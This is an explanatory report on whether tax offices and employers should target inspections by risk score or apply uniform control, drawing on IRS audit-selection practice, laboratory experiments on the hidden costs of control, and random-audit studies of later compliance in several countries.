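# Risk-targeted scrutiny versus uniform control when trustworthy and opportunistic agents look alike

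## Why is it hard to decide whom to inspect?

Risk-targeted scrutiny means inspecting some people, organisations or actions more than others because observable signs suggest they are more likely to be breaking a rule. Tax agencies, environmental regulators, employers and school inspectorates use forms of it. The main alternative is uniform control, which puts everyone under the same restriction or gives everyone the same chance of inspection. Choosing between them is hard because an authority usually can't see who is trustworthy.

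Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns and has the staff to audit only 50. Some filers are honest and others will cheat if they can get away with it, but their returns look much alike because filers report their own figures. Only an audit can show whether a return is truthful, and 950 returns will go unaudited however the office chooses.

In fiscal year 2013, the main field-audit programme of one division of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), marked about 1.6 million returns as potentially the most non-compliant and audited about 77,500 of them, or 5%. FairTax's *GAO Faults IRS Audit Selection Process* takes these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Audits are even rarer as a share of all individual returns, falling from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*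 (2022). The IRS has since lost nearly a third of its audit staff, as Money (2026) reported in May. Developers of AI systems must also choose what to inspect, because automated monitors can flag far more of a system's work than people can review.

### Three types and two errors

Economists treat the choice of whom to inspect as a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the tax office, relies on the conduct of the agent, here the taxpayer, and may check it. *Tax Compliance*, a survey of the research by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998), notes that a detective starts from a crime and looks for a suspect, whereas a tax examiner scans the records of people who may have done nothing wrong.

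The office would like to know each agent's type, a lasting disposition that determines how the agent behaves when unchecked. Only the agent could know it. An unconditional cooperator behaves well however closely they are checked, and declares a cash job because it seems right. A reciprocator gives more than required when trusted and less when controlled. They might declare the same untraceable cash job as long as the office treats them decently, but stop once it treats them as a suspect. These two types are the trustworthy agents. An opportunist behaves well only when the expected penalty makes it worthwhile.

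That last condition is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an opportunist hides some income and saves $1,000 in tax. If no audit comes, the gain is $1,000. If one comes, the opportunist pays the $1,000 after all, plus a penalty, which for civil fraud in the United States may be 75% of the unpaid tax, so $750. Cheating then stops paying, on average, once the chance of an audit reaches 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 57%. The general formula is 1/(1 + θ), where θ is the penalty as a fraction of the evaded tax. With 50 audits spread evenly over 1,000 returns the chance is 5%, and at 5% the penalty would have to be nineteen times the tax. (The sum assumes that an audit always uncovers the truth and that the filer cares only about average winnings.)

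Real taxpayers are much more honest than this. Andreoni and colleagues cite an IRS estimate that people reported 91.7% of the income they should have reported for 1992, when the agency audited only about 1% of returns. They suggest that people may overestimate the danger or fear the shame of exposure. Another possibility is that many filers aren't opportunists.

Nobody can tell a taxpayer's type from a return, or even from an audit. In 1988 the IRS intensively audited a random sample of households and found that about 40% had underpaid, 53% had paid correctly and 7% had overpaid. If the overpayments were honest mistakes, and a similar share of households underpaid by mistake, then about two-thirds of households meant to pay what they owed. But a correct return may come from an unconditional cooperator, a reciprocator, or an opportunist whose whole income is a salary that the employer has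 already reported, and an incorrect one may come from someone who made an arithmetic mistake.

The office can err by checking a trustworthy agent or by missing an opportunist. Checking a trustworthy agent wastes an audit and puts an honest person to trouble. If that person is a reciprocator, the check may also reduce their goodwill, an effect that experimenters have measured in the laboratory. Missing an opportunist loses the office the unpaid tax, and perhaps more if other people conclude that cheating is safe.

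One of the two errors is also easier to see than the other. The IRS tracks its no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any adjustment to the tax, as a rough measure of how many audits it could have spared people. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, notes that nearly half the audits of company returns picked by one older scoring system over four years ended that way. A manager who watches only this rate will miss the other error, because the returns of undetected opportunists are filed with the honest ones.

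### Ways to spend fifty audits

To compare the options with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 filers are opportunists who have cheated and the other 900 are trustworthy and have paid correctly. Suppose also that the office uses a risk score, computed from observable signs, to rank returns by expected violation, and that half of the returns at the top of the ranking belong to opportunists.

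| Option | Trustworthy filers audited | Opportunists caught | Opportunists missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Audit everyone (needs 1,000 audits) | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Audit 50 at random | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Audit the 50 highest scores | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Audit the 40 highest scores and 10 of the rest at random | about 29 | about 21 | about 79 |

Trusting everyone requires no inspections and offends nobody. It is sensible where opportunists are few or the stakes are small, but in a tax office it would make paying tax effectively voluntary.

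The simplest form of uniform control is to audit everyone. No opportunist escapes and no honest filer can feel singled out, but the office checks 900 trustworthy agents unnecessarily and needs twenty times its staff. In practice, uniform control has to use fewer staff, for example by applying the same restriction to everyone or giving everyone an equal chance of an audit.

A random audit gives that equal chance, so it too is uniform, even though only 50 people are audited. Nobody can avoid it by looking respectable, and the results describe the whole population of filers, which no other selection of 50 returns would do. But it spreads the audits thinly, since 5% is far below 57%, and most of them go to people who owe nothing. According to figures in Andreoni and colleagues, a random IRS audit around 1990 brought in an average of $289 in extra tax, while an ordinary, non-random one brought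 in more than $5,500. Risk scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, because the ordinary audits included special drives against abusive tax shelters.

Risk-targeted scrutiny does better than uniform control on both errors in the table. It also lets the office concentrate its audits where they can deter. If a calculating opportunist is deterred only by an audit chance of at least 57%, 50 audits can deter about 87 filers, so it matters which filers the office selects. Evidence from company taxation gives targeting some support. *Is Risk Profiling in Tax Audit Case Selection Rewarded?* (Eberhartinger, Safaei and colleagues, 2021) followed 16,492 firms in 54 countries from 2014 to 2017 and found less tax avoidance where the tax administration used risk profiling. The association held only in countries whose administrations employed data specialists and relatively many auditors, which suggests that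 risk scores do little without people to act on them. Other differences between the countries may explain part of the association.

Targeting is weakest at deterring people with low scores. If the office audits only the top 50, the remaining 950 face no risk of an audit, and an opportunist who works out what lowers the score can try to look like one of them. The scores may also be unfair or out of date. GAO found in 2024 that some of the risk scores in one IRS selection program differed by sex, and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

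A mixture keeps most audits for high scores and adds a random floor, a minimum chance of inspection for everyone, however low their risk score. In the table, this looks slightly worse than targeting because the table holds everyone's behaviour fixed and takes the quality of the score for granted. The floor is meant for cases where those assumptions fail. Ten audits among 960 returns give each filer about a 1% chance of inspection, which is far too low to deter an opportunist who does the calculation above, but the audits can reveal problems among returns the office thought were safe. IRS policy already leans this way. According to TIGTA, the agency is to pick enough returns from every class of taxpayer to treat all of them equitably, while also using statistics on where substantial error is likely.

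### Restriction and inspection

"Control" can mean either a restriction or an inspection. A restriction rules out the worst choices in advance, as when an employer sets a minimum output or a tax office refuses every deduction without a receipt. An inspection leaves all the choices open and may or may not happen. Accountants call these preventive and detective controls, and Christ, Emett and colleagues (2012) use the same terms to distinguish them in *The Effects of Preventive and Detective Controls on Employee Performance and Motivation*.

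Tax systems use both targeted scrutiny and uniform control. Employers and banks send the IRS a record of what they paid each person, and a computer matches it against the return. Filers can still report a false salary, so this isn't quite a restriction, but they have very little to gain by doing so. Such reporting covered about three-quarters of all income in 1992. Farmers and sole proprietors largely escape it, and the 1988 random audits found that they had understated their tax by an average of $1,058 and $827 respectively, compared with $289 for the whole population. They may differ from wage earners in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the lack of reporting.

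Evidence about restrictions imposed on everyone does not necessarily apply to audits. A restriction always applies to every agent, before anyone has acted, and a reciprocator who would have done far more than the minimum learns that the principal expected worse. A one-in-twenty chance of an audit is a much weaker signal of distrust, and most filers are never audited. The few who are may see it as bad luck if they know the selection was random, or as an accusation if they know it wasn't.

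Restrictions and inspections also affect opportunists differently. A restriction binds them whether or not they fear punishment, while an inspection deters them only if they believe they could be caught and the penalty would be large enough to matter. The principal may also learn less from a restriction. Under a strict minimum, everyone may deliver exactly the minimum, which makes the types harder to tell apart than before, whereas an inspection at least produces a finding about the agent inspected.

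Even if workers in an experiment slacken when an employer imposes a minimum, taxpayers may not do the same under a small risk of an audit. Taxpayers have less generosity to withdraw, since hardly anyone deliberately pays more tax than they owe. A disappointed reciprocator can instead be less honest about items that nobody can check, and the tax office would have trouble noticing the loss.

### How a tax agency makes a risk score

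In the traditional method, the IRS thoroughly audits a random sample of returns, now through its National Research Program, and records both what each filer reported and what the examiner found. Statisticians then look for the combination of entries that best separates the returns that needed correcting from those that didn't. The IRS has used the resulting formula, the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), since 1969 and keeps its details secret. The formula scores every new return, and those with the highest scores go first to screening, where staff decide which items, if any, to audit and what kind of employee should do it. DIF is only one route to an audit, and accounted for about 29% of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal year 2023.

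TIGTA describes a newer IRS model that learns from the current year's returns rather than from past audit results. It learns how the lines on a return usually relate to each other and computes an expected amount for each line the filer filled in. If a restaurant reports spending $400,000 on food and making $450,000 in sales, but returns with similar food spending mostly show sales of around $1 million, the sales line is far from its expected value and gets a high risk score. An examiner receives the three most suspicious items on each selected return and can ignore them or add others.

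An official usually decides whom to inspect. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found that officials make the decision with most of the IRS's AI tools for compliance and fraud. In Germany, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, an official must manually check every case the risk system flags.

DIF measures how closely a return resembles past returns that needed correcting, and the newer model measures how unusual a return is. Neither measures whether a taxpayer is trustworthy or opportunistic. An honest person who has an unusual year, such as one with a flood or a divorce, can score high on both, and an opportunist who keeps every figure ordinary can score low.

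It is also not always clear what makes one risk score better than another. The IRS has piloted a model that combines the risks on a tax return into a single score and uses it to choose whom to audit. The model yielded more tax per hour of examination, but it also led to more audits that changed nothing. Whether that is an improvement may depend on how much the government needs the revenue and how much it worries about losing the goodwill of honest filers. When the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on the pilot in May 2025, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

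A risk-scoring model also needs a steady supply of audits to learn from, and its performance depends on how those audits were chosen. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that, in simulations of a simplified version of the IRS's problem, models that learned only from random audits brought in $1.3 million to $6.2 million less in total than models that also learned from targeted ones. But targeted audits cover only people the agency already suspected, so a model that learns from them may reproduce those suspicions. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, and so fewer audits, the agency may not have enough data to retrain its models when a new tax law changes how people behave.

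## How much effort is lost when control falls on trustworthy people?

The case for sparing trustworthy people from checks is much stronger if checking them loses a lot of goodwill. Economists use the term "hidden cost of control" for the voluntary effort that agents withdraw because someone controls them. In the laboratory experiment that made the idea famous, a mild restriction cut what agents gave by half. Two decades later, the reaction still looks real, but its original size looks unusual. Experimenters who repeated the study mostly saw agents give less under control, but seldom by enough to offset what the restriction extracted from selfish agents. Evidence from workplaces is thinner and mixed.

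### The original experiment

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired people anonymously for a single round. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent then chose how many points to give up, and the principal received twice that number. An agent who gave 40 would leave both of them with 80. "Effort" in this game therefore means giving the principal money, and nobody did any actual work.

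Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment. The minimum ruled out only the lowest amounts, so an agent who wanted to give 40 could still do so.

If agents cared only about money, they would give nothing when left free and exactly the minimum when controlled. The principal could impose the minimum at no cost, so a principal who expected such agents would always impose it. Each agent stated how much they would give in each case before learning the principal's decision, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare two answers from the same person.

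| Minimum the principal could impose | Average x when free | Average x under the minimum | Change in the principal's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | −25.8 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −11.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | −2.6 |

The lowest minimum, 5 points, reduced the average gift the most, by 51%. The middle minimum reduced it by 24%, and the highest, 20 points, reduced it by only 5%, which may be due to chance. A minimum of 5 seems to have annoyed people while barely restraining anyone, since it could force at most 5 points out of an agent who would otherwise have given nothing. A minimum of 20 forced much more out of such agents, which roughly made up for what the others withdrew.

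### Who gave less

These averages combine agents who reacted in opposite ways. At the lowest minimum, 64% of agents gave less when controlled than when free, 16% gave the same and 20% gave more. At the highest minimum, the shares were 42%, 21% and 37%.

At the lowest minimum, these figures roughly match the shares of reciprocators, unconditional cooperators and opportunists, but they also depend on how much room the minimum leaves for giving less. An agent who resents control but would freely give 15 points can cut the gift to 5 under a minimum of 5, and then counts among those who gave less. Under a minimum of 20, the same agent has to give at least 20 and counts among those who gave more. So the fall from 64% to 42% doesn't show that people minded the higher minimum less, because some may have minded just as much but been unable to give less.

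The shares also allow a rough estimate of how much each resentful agent withdrew. For every 100 agents, the lowest minimum reduced total gifts by 1,290 points. If the 20 who gave more were opportunists whom the minimum pushed up from near zero, they added at most 100 points in total. The 64 who gave less must then have withdrawn between 1,290 and 1,390 points, or about 20 to 22 each, which is a lot compared with the average free gift of 25.

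The same calculation is much less informative at the highest minimum. The total fell by only 130 points per 100 agents, but the 37 who gave more could have added as much as 740, so the 42 who gave less may have withdrawn anywhere from 3 to 21 points each. The average can therefore fall only slightly despite a large loss of goodwill among trustworthy agents, if opportunists give enough extra to offset it.

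A uniform restriction can leave total compliance unchanged while replacing voluntary contributions from trustworthy agents with forced ones from opportunists. An authority that compares total compliance before and after the restriction may then wrongly conclude that nobody minded. A rule that reached only the opportunists would have secured their forced contributions without losing the voluntary ones.

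### Four repetitions

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with a total of 476 subjects. They used the low and middle minimums, 5 and 10, where the original effect had been largest. Their subjects were also students, though the mix of people differed between samples.

In most of the replications, many agents again gave less under a minimum than when left free, so hidden costs do not seem to be peculiar to one group of students. But these costs were usually too small to significantly outweigh the benefits of control. A principal who imposed a minimum of 5 lost half of the agent's gift in the original study, but in most of the replications could expect to do about as well as without a minimum, or better.

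The repetitions averaged 119 subjects each, or just under 60 pairs, so any one of them could have missed a moderate net loss. The four together are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the original halving is at the top of the range rather than typical.

After repeating Falk and Kosfeld's game, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave their subjects a questionnaire that Falk and Kosfeld had used in a separate study. It describes situations at work and asks people how motivated they would be. The new subjects said that control would demotivate them about as much as the original respondents had, yet they reacted less to control in the game than Falk and Kosfeld's subjects did.

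In the game, unlike the questionnaire, subjects' pay depended on the choices made. To see whether this mattered, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran another version in which 228 subjects played for hypothetical points and received a flat fee. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits.

A plausible reason is that when points are worth nothing, generosity is free, so few agents have reason to act opportunistically. A minimum then raises hardly anyone's contribution, while people who dislike control can still show it by giving less. When points are worth money, more agents act opportunistically, so control has more benefit. The finding doesn't explain why the original effect was so large, because Falk and Kosfeld paid their subjects for the points in the game. It does suggest caution with surveys that ask employees or taxpayers how they would respond to being checked,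 since these probably overstate the net harm.

Another experiment removes the conflict of interest from Falk and Kosfeld's original game. In that game the agent had to give up points to benefit the principal, so an agent who gave less also kept more. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a game with a principal, an agent and an investor, in which the principal's control limits how far the agent can repay the investor's trust. The principal and the agent had the same monetary interests, yet control still had hidden costs, although they were smaller when control came through impersonal rules. These costs are therefore unlikely to arise only because agents use resentment as an excuse to keep more for themselves.

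The claim that some trustworthy people give less under control has held up fairly well in these tests, but the stronger claim that control therefore backfires on average has not. Whether it backfires seems to depend on how many opportunists there are and how much more the restriction makes them give, which an authority would have to find out about its own population.

### Monitoring at work

The experiments above study restrictions, but tax offices and employers mostly use inspection. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor, 2002) describes a well-known field experiment on inspection at a company whose employees telephoned people to ask for donations. The employees earned more when they reported more successes, so they had a reason to claim pledges that nobody had made. The company called some of the supposed donors back to check.

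The experimenters varied how many of the false claims the company reported back to its staff. An employee who was seldom told about their false claims would conclude that the company was checking less. If all employees were opportunists, they would all then have cheated more. If they were all reciprocators who resented checks, they might even have cheated less.

A sizeable share of the employees made more false claims when the checks appeared to slacken, but a substantial share did not respond at all. Those who did not respond tended to feel that the employer treated them well. Sliwka (2007) summarises the result in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, writing that cheating varied less with the monitoring rate among employees with positive attitudes towards the employer.

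This supports the idea that types differ. It also gives some comfort to an authority that wants to leave trustworthy people alone, since many of these employees stayed honest when they could have got away with cheating. It offers little evidence that inspection does much hidden harm, because on balance more checking went with less cheating. However, two features of the setting may have kept any such harm small. The company changed its checks quietly, so no manager visibly decided to distrust anyone. The study also measured only fraud, which an honest employee may not commit however annoyed they are. They might instead be less friendly on the phone or stop staying late, which the call-backs would not have picked up.

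In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2016) tested whether monitoring one part of a job worsens behaviour in others. They hired students to identify euro coins, then checked some students' work and penalised mistakes. The checks improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, but they made students much less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or mild. Theft did not change, with about one student in ten stealing coins. Nobody penalised lateness, so students could retaliate that way without being punished.

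If that pattern is common, any hidden loss of effort is most likely to appear in related behavior that the authority doesn't inspect, such as how honestly a taxpayer reports cash income after an audit of their deductions.

*Intention-Based Reciprocity and the Hidden Costs of Control* (von Siemens, 2011) surveys several experiments from psychology and economics and concludes that monitoring reduces performance only where people perceive it as an attempt to control them. If so, a check that people see as routine or helpful may not reduce goodwill, but it is unclear how an authority could know in advance how people will see it.

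### Did the principal's distrust hurt?

An agent may give 25 points to a principal who demands nothing, but only 5 to one who demands at least 5. Preferences about money alone, even generous or egalitarian ones, can't explain this difference, because the agent can give 25 in both cases, with the same effect on both people's earnings. Something about the principal's decision itself must matter to the agent.

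Most of the agents who reacted negatively told Falk and Kosfeld that they saw the principal's decision to set a minimum as a signal of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. The natural explanation is that people dislike being distrusted and respond by giving less. It also fits Falk and Kosfeld's finding that agents gave more when the minimum was built into the game than when a principal had chosen the same minimum.

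Sliwka objects that the principal could not have distrusted the agent personally, because the experimenters matched them at random and they never met. The principal could only have held a belief about the participants in general. This is a fair point about the word "distrust", but it may not weaken the explanation much. People often resent suspicion that falls on them as members of a group. A shopper followed by a guard is unlikely to feel better on hearing that the guard follows everyone. The objection does show that the experiment tested a rather impersonal kind of distrust. A risk score that picks out one taxpayer's return is more personal and could in principle hurt more.

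The agents' other complaint was about freedom. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, treats autonomy as a basic human need, so people would dislike a restriction even if they thought the principal meant well. On this view, a random inspection should do less harm than a required minimum because it leaves every choice open.

### Did control reveal that others shirk?

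Sliwka's own explanation relies on conformists rather than hurt feelings. Conformists, a type this report has not yet discussed, are unsure what decent behaviour requires in an unfamiliar situation and look to other people for guidance. In his model, opportunists are always selfish, and fair agents behave like unconditional cooperators. Conformists act fairly if they believe that fair agents outnumber opportunists, and selfishly otherwise.

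The principal knows more than the agent about how trustworthy people are, perhaps from having employed many before, so the agent can learn from the principal's choice. A principal who leaves agents free must think that most people can be trusted, and one who imposes a minimum has presumably been let down in the past. A conformist agent infers from the choice how most people behave and does the same.

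The news is credible only if a pessimistic principal would not send the same signal to win over the conformists. An example with invented numbers shows when that holds. Suppose the minimum is 10 points, fair agents give 30 whatever happens, and selfish agents give as little as they can. Out of 100 agents, 20 are conformists. An optimistic principal knows that 56 of the other 80 are fair, and a pessimistic one knows that only 24 are.

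| | Average x if the principal leaves agents free | Average x if the principal imposes the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist: 56 fair, 24 selfish, 20 conformists | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Pessimist: 24 fair, 56 selfish, 20 conformists | 13.2 | 14.8 |

Conformists give 30 when the principal leaves them free and 10 when the principal controls them, so either principal gains 20 points per conformist by leaving them free. But the principal also loses 10 points for every selfish agent left free, and the pessimist has 56 selfish agents while the optimist has 24. The optimist therefore does better by trusting and the pessimist by controlling, and conformists are right to interpret the choice as they do. An optimist who knew each agent's type would still gain by controlling the selfish ones, since trust benefits the principal here only through what conformists infer from it.

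With these numbers, the argument holds if conformists make up between about 13% and 26% of the population. If there are fewer, even the optimist prefers control. If there are more, the pessimist starts to imitate the optimist, so people can no longer infer anything from being left free.

That upper limit poses a problem for Sliwka's account of the original experiment. If the minimum is only 5, a pessimist who leaves agents free gives up 5 points per selfish agent and gains 25 per conformist. The pessimist then benefits from imitation once conformists exceed about a sixth of the population. Yet 64% of Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave less under that minimum, and in the model only conformists do so. Perhaps the principals failed to calculate as the model assumes, or many of the 64% had another motive. The model fits better at the minimum of 20, where the limit is two-thirds and 42% gave less.

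There is some direct evidence that people read control this way. Experimenters told some principals how earlier agents had behaved, and told the new agents that these principals knew. Agents worked nearly 50% harder for an informed principal who chose a fixed wage without incentives than for an uninformed principal who chose the same contract. In a version of the game with a minimum of 10, the loss of effort under control was also slightly clearer when principals were informed, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

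On this account, the practical danger for an authority is signalling that many people cheat. A tax office that announces checks on everyone because evasion is widespread may persuade conformists that paying in full is foolish, whereas one that checks only a few suspicious returns implies that most people are honest. If Sliwka is right, part of the harm from control comes from what people infer from it about others, and targeting could reduce that harm.

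Sliwka also considers what happens when agents can leave. In a firm, strict control may drive away selfish employees who benefited from lax control, and if fair employees mind it less, they become the majority. Conformists, who copy their colleagues, then become fair too. But if control offends fair employees enough that they quit, it makes the workforce worse. Few taxpayers can leave, so the effect matters more for employers than for tax offices.

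### Did agents repay a kindness?

The third explanation is that leaving someone free is a favour, and that reciprocators return it. Von Siemens points out a paradox in this explanation. A reciprocator whom the principal leaves free gives more, and so ends up with less money than under control. If everyone reacted like that, leaving people free would make them poorer, so it would be odd to call it kind.

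He answers that the principal doesn't know who is a reciprocator. Freedom benefits an opportunist, who uses it to keep more money. Using a standard economic measure of kindness, he scores each choice between −½ and +½ according to how much it leaves the other person with, compared with the alternative. Leaving an opportunist free scores +½, while leaving a reciprocator free scores −½ because the reciprocator will spend more in return. The kindness of the decision is the average score over the people the principal might be facing.

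If 30% of agents are reciprocators and 70% are opportunists, the average is 0.7 × ½ − 0.3 × ½, or +0.2, so leaving agents free is kind and a sufficiently strong reciprocator rewards it. If 60% are reciprocators, the average is −0.1 and the explanation fails, because it only works when most agents would abuse the principal's trust.

This model is ingenious and accounts for the basic pattern without assuming that principals have special knowledge, but it fits the data imperfectly. In its basic form it requires reciprocators to be a minority, whereas nearly two-thirds of agents gave less at the lowest minimum. Von Siemens shows that other reasonable ways of measuring kindness allow a majority. The model also implies that nobody gives more than the minimum under control, but Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave an average of 12.2 points when the minimum was 5, so many gave more than they had to. Adding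 some unconditional cooperators to the model would probably fix this.

In a related theory by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, agents want to be well thought of by people they respect. A principal who leaves agents free seems generous, so agents work harder to earn that principal's good opinion. Sliwka doubts that this can explain behaviour between strangers who will never identify each other, and he raises the same objection about distrust.

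The data so far do not show which of these accounts is right, and several may be true of different people. Von Siemens suggests a way to distinguish his account, in which employees repay kindness, from those that rely on signals. A signal can only affect people who have something to learn from it. Experienced employees already know how their colleagues behave and what their boss is like, so they should learn little from a new control and lose little motivation. If they are instead repaying kindness, experience should make no difference. Laboratory games are new to nearly everyone who plays them, so on the signalling view they would exaggerate what happens in a settled workplace. Someone who has filed tax returns for thirty years resembles the experienced employee. An audit should hardly change their view of what other people do, but it could still sour their attitude to the tax office.

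## Do honest taxpayers comply less after an audit?

Honest taxpayers probably don't comply much less after an audit. In the best studies, taxpayers whose returns turned out to be correct went on reporting about as much as before, although a small drop could have gone unnoticed. People whom auditors caught underpaying usually reported more tax for several years. Some researchers find that compliance falls after certain kinds of audit. It isn't clear whether people became less motivated to comply or learned that auditors miss a lot.

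### Why random audits are the best test

Most audits reveal little about honest people, because tax offices choose returns that look suspicious. Random audits also reach people with low risk scores.

Random selection also makes the comparison fair. Tax offices tend to audit people in unusual years, and the next year usually looks more normal whether or not anyone audits them. In *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019) followed Norwegian taxpayers who had claimed high deductions but whom a random audit programme had left out. Their average deductions fell from 49,091 kroner to 36,267 the next year and 29,615 the year after. If the tax office had audited these people because of their high deductions, the whole fall might have looked like a response to the audit. When selection is random, this natural fall is the same for audited and unaudited people,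 so any difference between them is due to the audit.

Even a random audit can't prove that someone is honest, partly because auditors miss things. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, cite a 1991 estimate that senior tax examiners detect only about half of what they should. So the filers whom auditors clear include both honest people and undetected evaders. Finding a comparison group is also hard, because nobody knows which unaudited filers an auditor would have cleared.

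### People whose returns were correct

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the United Kingdom. In *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, Gemmell and Ratto (2012) compared taxpayers the authority had audited at random in 2000 with taxpayers it had not audited. Audited taxpayers complied less afterwards if the auditors had cleared them and more if the auditors had caught them. Taken at face value, this means that audits damage the goodwill of the people who least needed checking.

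The comparison is flawed because Gemmell and Ratto set the cleared taxpayers against unaudited people in general, including those who would have failed an audit. Suppose the cleared group contains many pensioners on steady incomes, while the unaudited group also includes traders whose businesses are growing. The cleared group will then seem to have become less compliant even if the audit had no effect on anyone.

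*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) raises and addresses this objection, using eleven years of data from the same UK programme, from 1998/99 to 2008/09. The authority selected more than 53,000 returns at random and completed about 34,600 audits, without telling people that their selection was random. The programme sets a random floor on scrutiny, though a very low one, since each filer's chance of selection was about 4 in 10,000 a year. Auditors found 53% of the returns correct, 11% wrong but with no tax underpaid, and 36% underpaid.

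For each verdict, Advani and colleagues compared people who had already been audited with people who would later be audited and receive the same verdict. For example, they would compare someone cleared in 2000 with someone cleared in 2003. They checked whether each person's tax was higher than in the year before the audit. The table gives the change in the chance that it was higher, in percentage points.

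| Auditor's verdict | 1 year after | 3 years after | 5 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.2 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Mistake, but no tax underpaid | +10.9 | +13.5 | +16.0 |
| Underpaid, no penalty | +17.4 | +13.3 | +11.9 |
| Underpaid, with penalty | +18.0 | +17.1 | +12.8 |

The changes for people with correct returns are tiny and go in both directions, though the margins of error allow a fall of roughly three to five points in any one year. The measure also records only whether someone's tax went up, not by how much, so a few large cuts would barely affect it. Even so, this is a better comparison than Gemmell and Ratto's, and it does not support their finding about cleared taxpayers.

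A Norwegian study provides similar evidence. In *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied one line of the tax return, "Other deductions", where people claim expenses such as a home office or investment fees. From 2009 to 2011, the tax administration randomly audited about a tenth of those who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner on this line. The sample contains 2,238 people whose claims auditors accepted, 1,238 whose claims they rejected at least in part, and 26,775 whom they did not audit.

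People with rejected claims deducted 2,876 kroner less the following year, a drop of about 12%, and were still deducting about 5% less in the fifth year. In a later version of the paper, Hebous and colleagues report that the improvement lasted six years. Deductions by people with accepted claims did not change significantly, with yearly estimates ranging from 400 kroner less to 123 kroner more.

A resentful taxpayer would presumably claim more, so the relevant figure is the upper end of the margin of error, which is between about 800 and 1,500 kroner a year, or at most 7% of the average claim. When Hebous and colleagues instead matched audited people with similar unaudited ones, all six yearly estimates for the cleared group suggested larger claims, by 377 to 1,662 kroner, though only the last was statistically significant, and only weakly. At the 28% tax rate of the time, an extra deduction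 of 1,000 kroner cost the government 280 kroner, or less than $50, so if these audits did make honest people comply less, the average loss was small.

Resentment might instead appear somewhere the auditor didn't look, as lateness did in the coin-sorting experiment. Hebous and colleagues found no sign that audits of deductions also affected the income people reported. But this is a fairly weak test, because employers and banks report most Norwegian income directly to the tax authority, which leaves people little income they could hide.

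Løyland and colleagues studied a larger Norwegian programme from 2013. The tax administration randomly audited 15,000 of about 310,000 people with high self-reported deductions, mostly to gather data for a risk score. The study covers the wage earners and people on pensions or benefits in this group. Auditors corrected about a fifth of the audited returns. Over the next four years, audited people claimed on average a total of 6,707 kroner less in deductions than unaudited people.

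The response depended heavily on the risk score, which runs from 0 to 1. Below 0.25, auditors corrected 5% of returns, and the audits had almost no later effect. Above 0.75, they corrected more than 40%, and later deductions fell by nearly 18,000 kroner.

The auditors worked from their offices, and most people whose deductions passed never learned of the check, so the result can't settle whether audits make low-risk people resentful. Some of the cleared taxpayers in the study by Hebous and colleagues were also unaware of their audits, which may have diluted any effect of resentment there. The result does suggest that a tax office can avoid the problem when it can verify a return from records it already holds, because it then doesn't need to contact the honest filer.

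### Honest mistakes and deliberate evasion

Some taxpayers underpay without meaning to. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, separates them from deliberate underpayers using over 17,000 random audits of self-employed people in Denmark between 2006 and 2017. Compliance officers had recorded how serious each case was, and Christiansen used these records to sort underpayers by their apparent willingness to follow the rules. The study compared audited people with those whose audit had not yet happened.

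Over five years, taxpayers who had erred unintentionally increased their tax payments by a total of 340% of the original adjustment, so an audit that uncovered 1,000 kroner would lead to another 3,400 kroner in later payments. Deliberate evaders' payments rose immediately by 38% of the adjustment, which Christiansen attributes to rules that let people defer tax, but the lasting effect was negligible.

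This is encouraging for anyone worried that audits damage goodwill. Most people who make honest mistakes are presumably unconditional cooperators or reciprocators, and the audit seems to have taught them rather than discouraged them. However, officers may judge intent partly by manner, and a taxpayer who is apologetic and helpful during the audit may be more likely both to get the benefit of the doubt and to pay properly later.

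The British results are less clear about deliberate evaders. In the table above, people who received a penalty, generally because the authority thought they had underpaid deliberately, improved about as much as people who had made innocent mistakes. However, the British figures show how many people paid more, while the Danish figures show how much more they paid. Evidence from random US audits is closer to the Danish pattern. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, found that audits raised later tax payments substantially but affected sophisticated taxpayers less.

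People who pay more after an audit have not necessarily become more honest. Advani and colleagues compared different kinds of income and found that the increase in reported pension income had hardly faded six years after its peak, while the increase in reported self-employment income and dividends was close to zero after three. A pension changes little from year to year, so the taxpayer can't easily hide it again once an auditor has seen it, but a trader can still claim to have had a bad year. If people had become more honest, or more afraid of another audit, the increase should have lasted about as long for every kind of income. Advani and colleagues conclude that audits work mainly by giving the tax authority information.

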